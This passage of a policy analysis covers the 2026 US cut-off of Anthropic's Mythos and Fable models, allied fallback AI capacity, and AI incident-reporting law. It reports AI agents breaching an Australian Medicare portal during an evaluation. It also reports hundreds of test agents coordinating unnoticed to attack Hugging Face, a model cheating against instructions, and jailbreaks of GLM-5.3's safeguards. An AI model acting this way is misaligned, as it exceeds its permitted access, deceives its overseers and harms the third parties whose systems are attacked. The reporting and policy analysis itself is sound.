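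Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. By 30 June Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of American organisations, and was still working with the government to widen access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. The licence requirement no longer applied, but American officials still had a say over which allied defenders got the model.

### How an "is-informed" letter works

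Export controls usually begin with a public rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists an item, and anyone who wants to send it abroad can look up whether they need a licence. The bureau can act much faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The bureau sent such letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

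When Nvidia ships a chip, it is clear what leaves the country. An engineer in Toronto who asks Fable a question gets an answer over the internet, while the model stays on a server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- **The weights**, the billions of numbers that make up the model. They fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers it might need to repair the safeguards.
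- **The answers**, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled product. This could justify limits on certain answers about hacking, but hardly a ban on all use.
- **Access to the running model**, whatever the user asks.

Lutnick chose to control access to the models, which was new. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had that power already.

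The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in New York counts as sending it to her home country. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from this doctrine because of the harm to American business. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited names only certain countries, but he applied the licence requirement to New Zealanders as well as Russians.

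Commerce's best legal argument probably concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If they can, access to a model gradually sends some of its technology abroad. But Harvard Law Review's essay points out that programmers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

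On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, but that did not settle whether it had the power to impose one. Mayer Brown suggests a more durable method, in which the bureau would list the technical thresholds that concern it under an existing holding category for new technologies. Developers could then know the limits before reaching them. A government that wants lasting control has good reason to use this method, because a court could strike down an improvised order during a real emergency.

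### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, an executive order set up a voluntary process for the government and developers to cooperate on new frontier models. Anthropic's commitments at the end of the month suggest how it would work. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised officials early access to the model and its safeguards. The officials would run their own tests before general release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. Anthropic would also report serious ways around its safeguards and take part in the clearinghouse the order created for software vulnerabilities.

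HSF Kramer questions how voluntary government review of AI models is. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but it still received the directive. Any developer can still decline a review, but it now knows that the Commerce Department may send it a directive by letter.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. It called this a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

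OpenAI's delay weakens the suspicion that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had celebrated the directive and recalled with satisfaction that the Pentagon had thrown the company out. Rozenshtein noted in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, but eleven days later it was restricting OpenAI's model too. It still treated the companies differently, threatening Anthropic with prosecution but only making a request of OpenAI.

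By August, officials and developers were also discussing safety measures in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the measures as secret and reported that companies were offering ideas in order to keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Without the text, operators cannot tell whether the measures cover testing, access or laboratory security, and allies do not know whether their own access is affected.

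The government's role grew in the autumn. It reportedly asked for new models to be held back from Britain's testing institute, and it took part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access. Both arrangements depend on the companies' agreement, as does the accord that developers signed at the White House in September. Michael's comments in October suggest that some officials still want the option of export controls if agreement fails.

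### The security experts' letter

Security specialists organised against the directive within days. Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive, led an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Press totals differ because the list of signatories grew quickly. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported more than 30 signatories, SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* more than 100, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* more than 120. The signatories included staff of Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom.

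The signatories wanted the controls lifted and a new process for judging AI risk. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they accepted that Mythos-class models can find flaws and write working exploits but denied that this ability was unique. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could also do what had alarmed officials. By their account, the directive therefore deprived defenders of a tool for which attackers had several substitutes.

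The argument against control is much stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. A supporter of control can accept everything he said about Fable and still want a licence for Mythos. Lutnick did the opposite on 26 June, when he released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and kept Fable under control. Mythos partners had been vetted, while Fable was open to anyone, so his order makes sense only if he was more worried about who the users were than about what each product could do.

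### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tested the experts' claim after reviewing Amazon's report, in which Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, and Kimi K2.7. It concluded that the bypass had unlocked no capability unique to Mythos. It added that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were extraordinarily strong.

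If these results are right, the report was a poor reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The best counterargument is that the demonstration was only a sample, and a minor hole in the safeguards may mean that a larger one is nearby. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the safeguards are the main thing keeping Mythos's abilities from the public, and officials cannot know within a day how serious a hole is. This justifies a short suspension while experts investigate, but not a worldwide licence requirement of indefinite length. The government withdrew the requirement after two weeks of testing.

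Anthropic proposes a scale that would help officials decide faster. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June report would score low on the first two criteria. Because developers drafted the scale, a government would want to set the thresholds itself. But an agreed measure would have given both sides a firmer basis for their argument than a phone call and a report that few people had seen.

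Outsiders could not check either side's claims in June. Amazon's paper was not public, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026), and Lutnick's letter included no technical findings. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the vulnerabilities or full test results. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it. If true, the government had a much stronger case than the one it made, and comparisons with weaker models were irrelevant. Governments often have to protect such intelligence, but they can show it in confidence to a court or a congressional committee.

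### Whether controls can slow the spread

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare, a website on national security law, that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. A letter to Anthropic does not affect the open-weight models that Chinese developers publish.

Supporters of control can answer that it only needs to delay attackers' access to these capabilities. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, testers gave the Chinese model 41 tasks to develop exploits for recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 tasks, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures measure the capability that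 safeguards and controls withhold. The gap was narrower on a simulated company network, where Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Control over the closed models therefore still keeps valuable capabilities from attackers, but the advantage is temporary.

As with Anthropic's own restrictions, the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. The power company with the faulty routers gains nothing from the delay if the same control keeps the router manufacturer from finding the flaw.

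### The cost to allied defenders

The June directive made no exception for allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the directive shut out cyber defenders from partner countries as well as foreign staff of American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users abroad lost access without warning and that their contracts gave them no remedy. The loss lasted eighteen days, which is short compared with the months a power company may wait to install a patch, but allied security teams could not have known that in June.

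The damage can reach the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications. A Japanese utility that loses a defensive tool becomes a less reliable supplier to the American military. *Mythos danger false alarm*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that officials overstated the added risk and gave allies good reason to doubt American suppliers.

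A better-designed control could avoid much of this. Commerce could approve allied banks, utilities and cyber agencies in advance, require them to protect their logins, and let them keep using the models while it investigates a reported weakness. The exemptions of 26 June showed that Commerce can name trusted users and cover their foreign employees. But it took two weeks, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Allied governments have to plan for the possibility of the same treatment under the next letter, which is one reason some want their own capabilities.

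## The case for national fallback capability

An allied government can bargain for better treatment under the next American order, but it cannot veto it. Supporters of a national fallback conclude that a state that relies on frontier models made elsewhere needs a capability it can run by itself. After the June cut-off, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

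Woodward and Rogoyski made the fullest case for national fallback capability in August. They point out that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so nearly every other state uses these models as a customer. A supplier's engineers can repair an ordinary outage, but not one caused by a legal order. Attackers lose much less from such an order, since they can still use open-weight models or pose as ordinary customers.

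The two researchers think countries can gain a kind of independence that is much cheaper than building a company like Anthropic. They do not want every country to build one, and they think almost none could.

### Running a model and training one

To train a frontier model, a developer processes huge amounts of text and code on tens of thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months. This produces a file containing the model's weights. Running the model, called inference, means loading that file onto far fewer chips and sending the model questions.

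Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster, the usual size for frontier training in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and the state would also have to recruit researchers whom the leading developers pay very well. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 for running it, and Kimi K3 is unusually large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, that is 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight modern AI chips. A national service with many users would need more servers, but it would not need a new power station.

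A country that tried to train its own frontier model would also find that keeping up gets more expensive each year. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better methods halve the computing needed for a fixed level of ability roughly every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, a frontier run would cost about 12 times as much as it does today, while training a model as capable as today's would cost one-eighth as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that growth at the frontier may be slowing. Even so, a determined state can usually afford to match last year's frontier model, but rarely the current one.

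### Six layers and what they cost

The strategy combines six measures because each fails in a different way. It includes costs for only three of them, and these are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What the state gets | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Published grounds for a cut-off, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies | No estimate |
| Domestic computing | Servers under national control for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
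| Stored open-weight models | Copies that nobody can withdraw, adapted to local needs | Under $10 million per adapted model |
| Pooled regional capacity | A share of computing that a small state could not afford alone | No estimate |
| Testing skill | People who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Basic security | Patching, protected logins and monitoring | No estimate |

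Guarantees cost little money but may require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. A guarantee is also weakest in an emergency, when the producer state has the most reason to break it.

The second and third layers work only together, since weights are useless without chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep the weights on their own disks, because a government or company can shut down a hosting service as easily as a chatbot. The supply of open models is also uncertain. In July, start-ups, Microsoft and Nvidia protested after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese ones. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing models, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according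 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A state with a stored copy can keep using it despite such restrictions or delays, but the copy falls further behind the most capable models every month.

Pooling fallback capacity makes sense for small countries, and the European Union already shares supercomputers. But a cut-off would affect every member on the same day, so they need to agree in advance whose power grid the shared capacity would protect first.

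A government needs testing skill to know whether its fallback is good enough. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Any country with a few specialists and enough computing power can run such tests on an open model without asking its developer.

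Similarly, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep control of the systems that run those models.

### The day access ends

Suppose the power company with the faulty routers is Dutch and uses an American AI model to sort 2,000 security alarms a day, match suppliers' notices to the company's equipment, and check suspected flaws in router code. At six one morning, the model stops responding.

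The power stays on, because the model does not control the grid. But without it, the company's analysts can read only about 200 alarms a day. The developer can tell them only that it has received an order. Another American supplier could receive the same order tomorrow, and a new contract would take weeks. Somebody suggests a free chatbot hosted in China, but that would mean sending the network's logs to a foreign company. By evening the analysts are reading only the alarms that look worst, and the router check has stopped halfway.

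A company with a fallback would follow a procedure it had rehearsed:

1. It cancels the old model's logins, so that nobody can misuse them.
2. It connects its alarm system to an open-weight model on a server in the Netherlands.
3. It runs last month's alarms through that model, including some real break-ins, to see what the model misses.
4. It lets the model read logs but not change settings, and an engineer reviews its findings.
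5. It passes the unfinished router check to the manufacturer or the national cyber agency.

By the afternoon the company is processing alarms again, but with more mistakes than before. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that sorting logs, ranking patches and reviewing code do not need a frontier model. They rightly recommend testing the switch regularly, because a company that first tries step 2 on the day it is needed will probably take a week to complete it. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running a model locally must also handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself. A national centre could do this for small utilities without staff to spare.

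Their advice to use two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, is harder for such a company to follow. In practice that means using one American and one Chinese service, and few European regulators would want substation logs sent to China.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face fell back on open models to defend itself because it could not get access to a capable enough frontier model, according to a software executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

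### How good is the fallback?

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI published on 23 July, found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, but well behind the top American models. On ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test that gives credit for partial progress, starting with causing a crash, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

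The testers called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its builders had deliberately included.

The main problem for someone choosing a fallback is that both tests measure attack. ExploitBench begins after somebody has found the flaw and ends before anybody repairs it. Kimi K3's low score means it would be a poor choice for proving that a flaw is exploitable, but is little evidence of how well it would sort the Dutch company's alarms. Its performance in a contest to find flaws in real systems would be a better sign of its usefulness to defenders. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports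 that Tenzai, a security company, won a three-month contest of this kind in the summer with Z.ai's open-weight models. The targets included networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Tenzai's staff are specialists, though, so a utility should not expect the same results.

Open models have also improved since July:

- **GLM-5.2 (June)** matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI also rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost never managed to exploit Firefox. The best open model of June was therefore still short of the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.
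- **GLM-5.3 (August)** seems to have nearly made that jump. In Anthropic's tests it produced working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models, but other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. The US government's estimate puts it about four months behind the leading American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

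A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models are about six months behind, a state that stored the best one in December has a model closer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the two that succeeded.

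Reliability is a separate worry. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. An operator can tolerate this in a model that only reads logs, but should not let such a model change settings in a substation.

The same openness helps attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. A state does not add to this danger by storing a model that is already published, but it does by lobbying for developers to keep publishing stronger ones. Supporters of fallback capability have not resolved that conflict.

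### The European Union's plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 7 July, less than four weeks after the American letter. It promises a "European Blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for deciding which European organisations should get access to advanced models. The blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will look into buying access jointly for member states. It also aims to let defenders run models on the EU's own AI computing centres, but has set no date.

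These are sensible measures, but the Commission could have written most of them even without the events of June. The blueprint is only guidance, so an American developer can ignore it. A planned testing platform will let operators try models on simulated systems, but operators must arrange their own access to the models, which they would lose in a cut-off.

Beyond a fallback, the Commission says the EU must develop its own frontier models. It puts the cost at "hundreds of billions of euro", mostly from private investors, and says that not doing so may cost even more. Woodward and Rogoyski are more doubtful. The EU plans four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, while one American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The German Marshall Fund thinks full technological sovereignty is neither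 achievable nor a practical goal, and expects Europe to put its national security data on home-grown systems first. France's domestic intelligence agency has already announced that it will replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm.

The EU is rich enough that trying to build its own frontier model is not absurd, but the model would be years away. A power company in Rotterdam needs a fallback before then.

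### Britain as a dependent state

Britain has excellent researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns London-based DeepMind. The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model for release in late 2026. The model will run on Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer that draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying the layers of the AI stack it can afford, and that its remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

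Its testing institute, AISI, is the best of those layers, but it depends on Americans for access to closed models and needed an American security company's help to build the hardened test network. It also has trouble keeping up with the models. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

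### The comparison with GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to build their own AI, as they did with satellite navigation, because nobody fully believes a promise of continued supply. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse with AI, since the promise would also depend on private companies with duties to their shareholders.

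The comparison with Galileo explains why allies want an alternative, but is a poor guide to what they should build. The EU approved Galileo in 2002 and its first services began in 2016. A satellite that locates a ship to within a few metres is still useful years later, because ships don't become harder to locate. A defensive AI model has to cope with attackers whose own models keep improving, so one that took 14 years to build would be useless by the time it was finished. However, anyone can download GLM-5.3 for free, whereas Europe had no free satellites to use as a backup in 2002. A modest AI backup is therefore cheap and quick to set up, while matching the leading model would require continual spending.

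Washington can also be more selective about who gets access to AI than about who receives a signal broadcast by satellite. In June it exempted named organisations within two weeks, so an ally might keep its access by accepting American conditions.

### Was June an exception?

Critics of the fallback argument can point out that the controls lasted only 18 days. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong incentive to lobby against a repeat. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works, though they admit they are generalising from a single case.

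Another worldwide cut-off looks unlikely, partly because Washington has found it can get much of what it wants by asking. But when a quiet request delays a model's release to allies, they still go without it in the meantime. Access can also end for commercial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading developers depend heavily on investors' confidence, and a developer in financial trouble could raise its prices or drop a product. A fallback is useful in all these cases, so a cheap one is justified even if another cut-off like June's is unlikely, whereas the argument for spending hundreds of billions depends on how likely one is.

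### American chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that national data centres full of American chips mostly move a country's dependence from one American product to another, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

This is a strong objection to calling the projects sovereign, but a weaker one to using them as a fallback. A chip that a Dutch data centre has bought and installed keeps working after an export ban, while access to a model on an American server can be cut off within hours. The ban would start to cause problems when chips failed or the centre wanted newer ones, so the government would have months or years to negotiate. Both producer states themselves depend on factories in Taiwan for advanced chips.

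### Money and people taken from patching

One objection to building a national fallback is that the money could provide more protection if spent elsewhere. A government with $100 million, for example, could buy servers for a fallback or replace routers that no longer get patches. Woodward and Rogoyski concede much of this objection. They write that for a state with little money, a pound spent on the basic security of infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training models.

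They do not make the same comparison for running models, where it is closer. A fallback can help decide which patches to install first, and one national installation can serve hundreds of operators. But staff are harder to share than servers. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were already strained after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October. Time that engineers spend maintaining a model that may never be needed is time they can't spend replacing routers. A small country would do best to start with a stored model, a few rented servers at home and a rehearsal twice a year, and spend the rest of its money on replacing routers.

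## The case for legal duties in place of voluntary talks

A fallback helps when a foreign model becomes unavailable, but not when a developer conceals a danger. Supporters of legal duties think voluntary talks work worst in such cases, because the information would embarrass those who have it. An AI developer will readily tell a bank how good its new model is at finding flaws, because that advertises the model. It has less reason to mention that the model escaped its controls during a test. A power company may be just as reluctant to tell its regulator that 40 of its routers no longer get patches.

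They therefore want legislatures to make developers test their models and report what goes wrong, and to make suppliers and operators repair known flaws by a deadline. In the router example, a law could give the power company 30 days after the March patch to install it or disconnect the routers from other networks, and require the company to tell the regulator which it had done. Planned maintenance would still be in September, but the company could no longer leave the routers exposed until then.

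### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent running on an unreleased model got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was searching for answers during an evaluation, and it read unpublished statistics. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

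Kwon told the inquiry that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary actions and would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". If his account is right, nobody set out to hide the breach. Staff improvised because they had no rule to follow, and Australia waited at least ten days after OpenAI knew. The case for a legal duty therefore does not depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith.

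A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have informed Canberra at least a week earlier, and perhaps more than a month. The law would have made no difference in June or July, when OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. The company found it only because it was reviewing its training incidents after a worse one.

Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that in that July incident, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested attacked Hugging Face after exchanging 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, so a duty to report is of little use without a duty to monitor.

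CNA reported that OpenAI and other AI companies later disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Voluntary practice has improved since. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model misuses the internet. The week before the hearing, the company had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. No law required these steps, but both companies took them after a scandal, and a developer that has not had one feels less pressure to look for problems.

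Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the Australian government was also slow. A reporting law would have to name an office to read the reports and act on them, or the next notice could also end up in a general inbox.

### What the European Union can require

The European Union has the broadest powers over developers. Its AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, test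 a model itself, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, a European version of the Medicare breach might not have been reportable. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Reading unpublished statistics would probably not qualify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agent in Australia was running on an unreleased model. But the Commission's guidelines take a broader view of when a provider's duties begin, so a developer could not be sure whether those duties applied.

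OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025. Signatories promise to file a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, or within two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. But a company can decline to sign, as Meta did.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. They agreed only to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Much of the discussion was about paying for European models and data centres. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reported that a preparatory note mentioned that cyber risks could affect critical infrastructure, and that António Costa, president of the European Council, said the EU's experience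 with the AI Act could help it shape international standards.

### Britain's inspectors without a law

Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that "we will legislate wherever necessary." He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. For AI, Britain already has more than a hundred technical experts at the AI Security Institute, but their access depends on developers' agreement.

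Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for the institute. The bill covers 12 infrastructure sectors and was before the House of Lords in October. Lord Birt thinks it leaves out too much of the economy and has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government has rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq.

The government will also examine how organisations could identify and report "near miss incidents", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could have, and the Medicare breach arguably was one. A near-miss rule could therefore cover incidents that the EU's definition does not. But the government has promised only to examine the idea, which creates no legal duty, and Narayan set out no timetable.

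A reporter asked a British minister whether the country's safeguards were futile when Washington wanted companies to regulate themselves. He answered that Britain would work with its allies but go further where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

### Pledges and unfinished rules in the United States

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor may well find things a company would rather keep quiet, and the accord gives banks and allied governments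 no legal right to hear about them.

On 12 November Trump's AI task force, a group of advisers, discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. It also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. Infobae noted that the government's statement left open whether reporting would be voluntary. Press accounts of the meeting mentioned no decisions.

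Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its duties have still not begun. The law would require infrastructure companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 and to exempt most small businesses.

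The law covers incidents that a company experiences itself. If an AI developer's agent broke into a hospital's systems, the duty to report would probably fall on the hospital, which might not know about the break-in. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent reading someone's files would probably not count.

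| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful models sold in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, model security, reports of serious incidents | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | First reports within two to fifteen days | Voluntary to join |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 12 infrastructure sectors | Stronger security and reporting | Before Parliament |
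| UK near-miss reporting | Undecided | Undecided | Under examination |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Unenforceable |
| US reporting law of 2022 | Mostly larger companies in 16 sectors | Incident reports within 72 hours | Passed, duties not in effect |
| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | In effect since January |

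### A written record for closed briefings

A warning can also create legal problems for the people who receive it. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues this about the April meeting at which Bessent and Powell briefed bank chiefs, in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Shah writes that the meeting produced no written record, though outsiders can be sure only that officials did not publish one.

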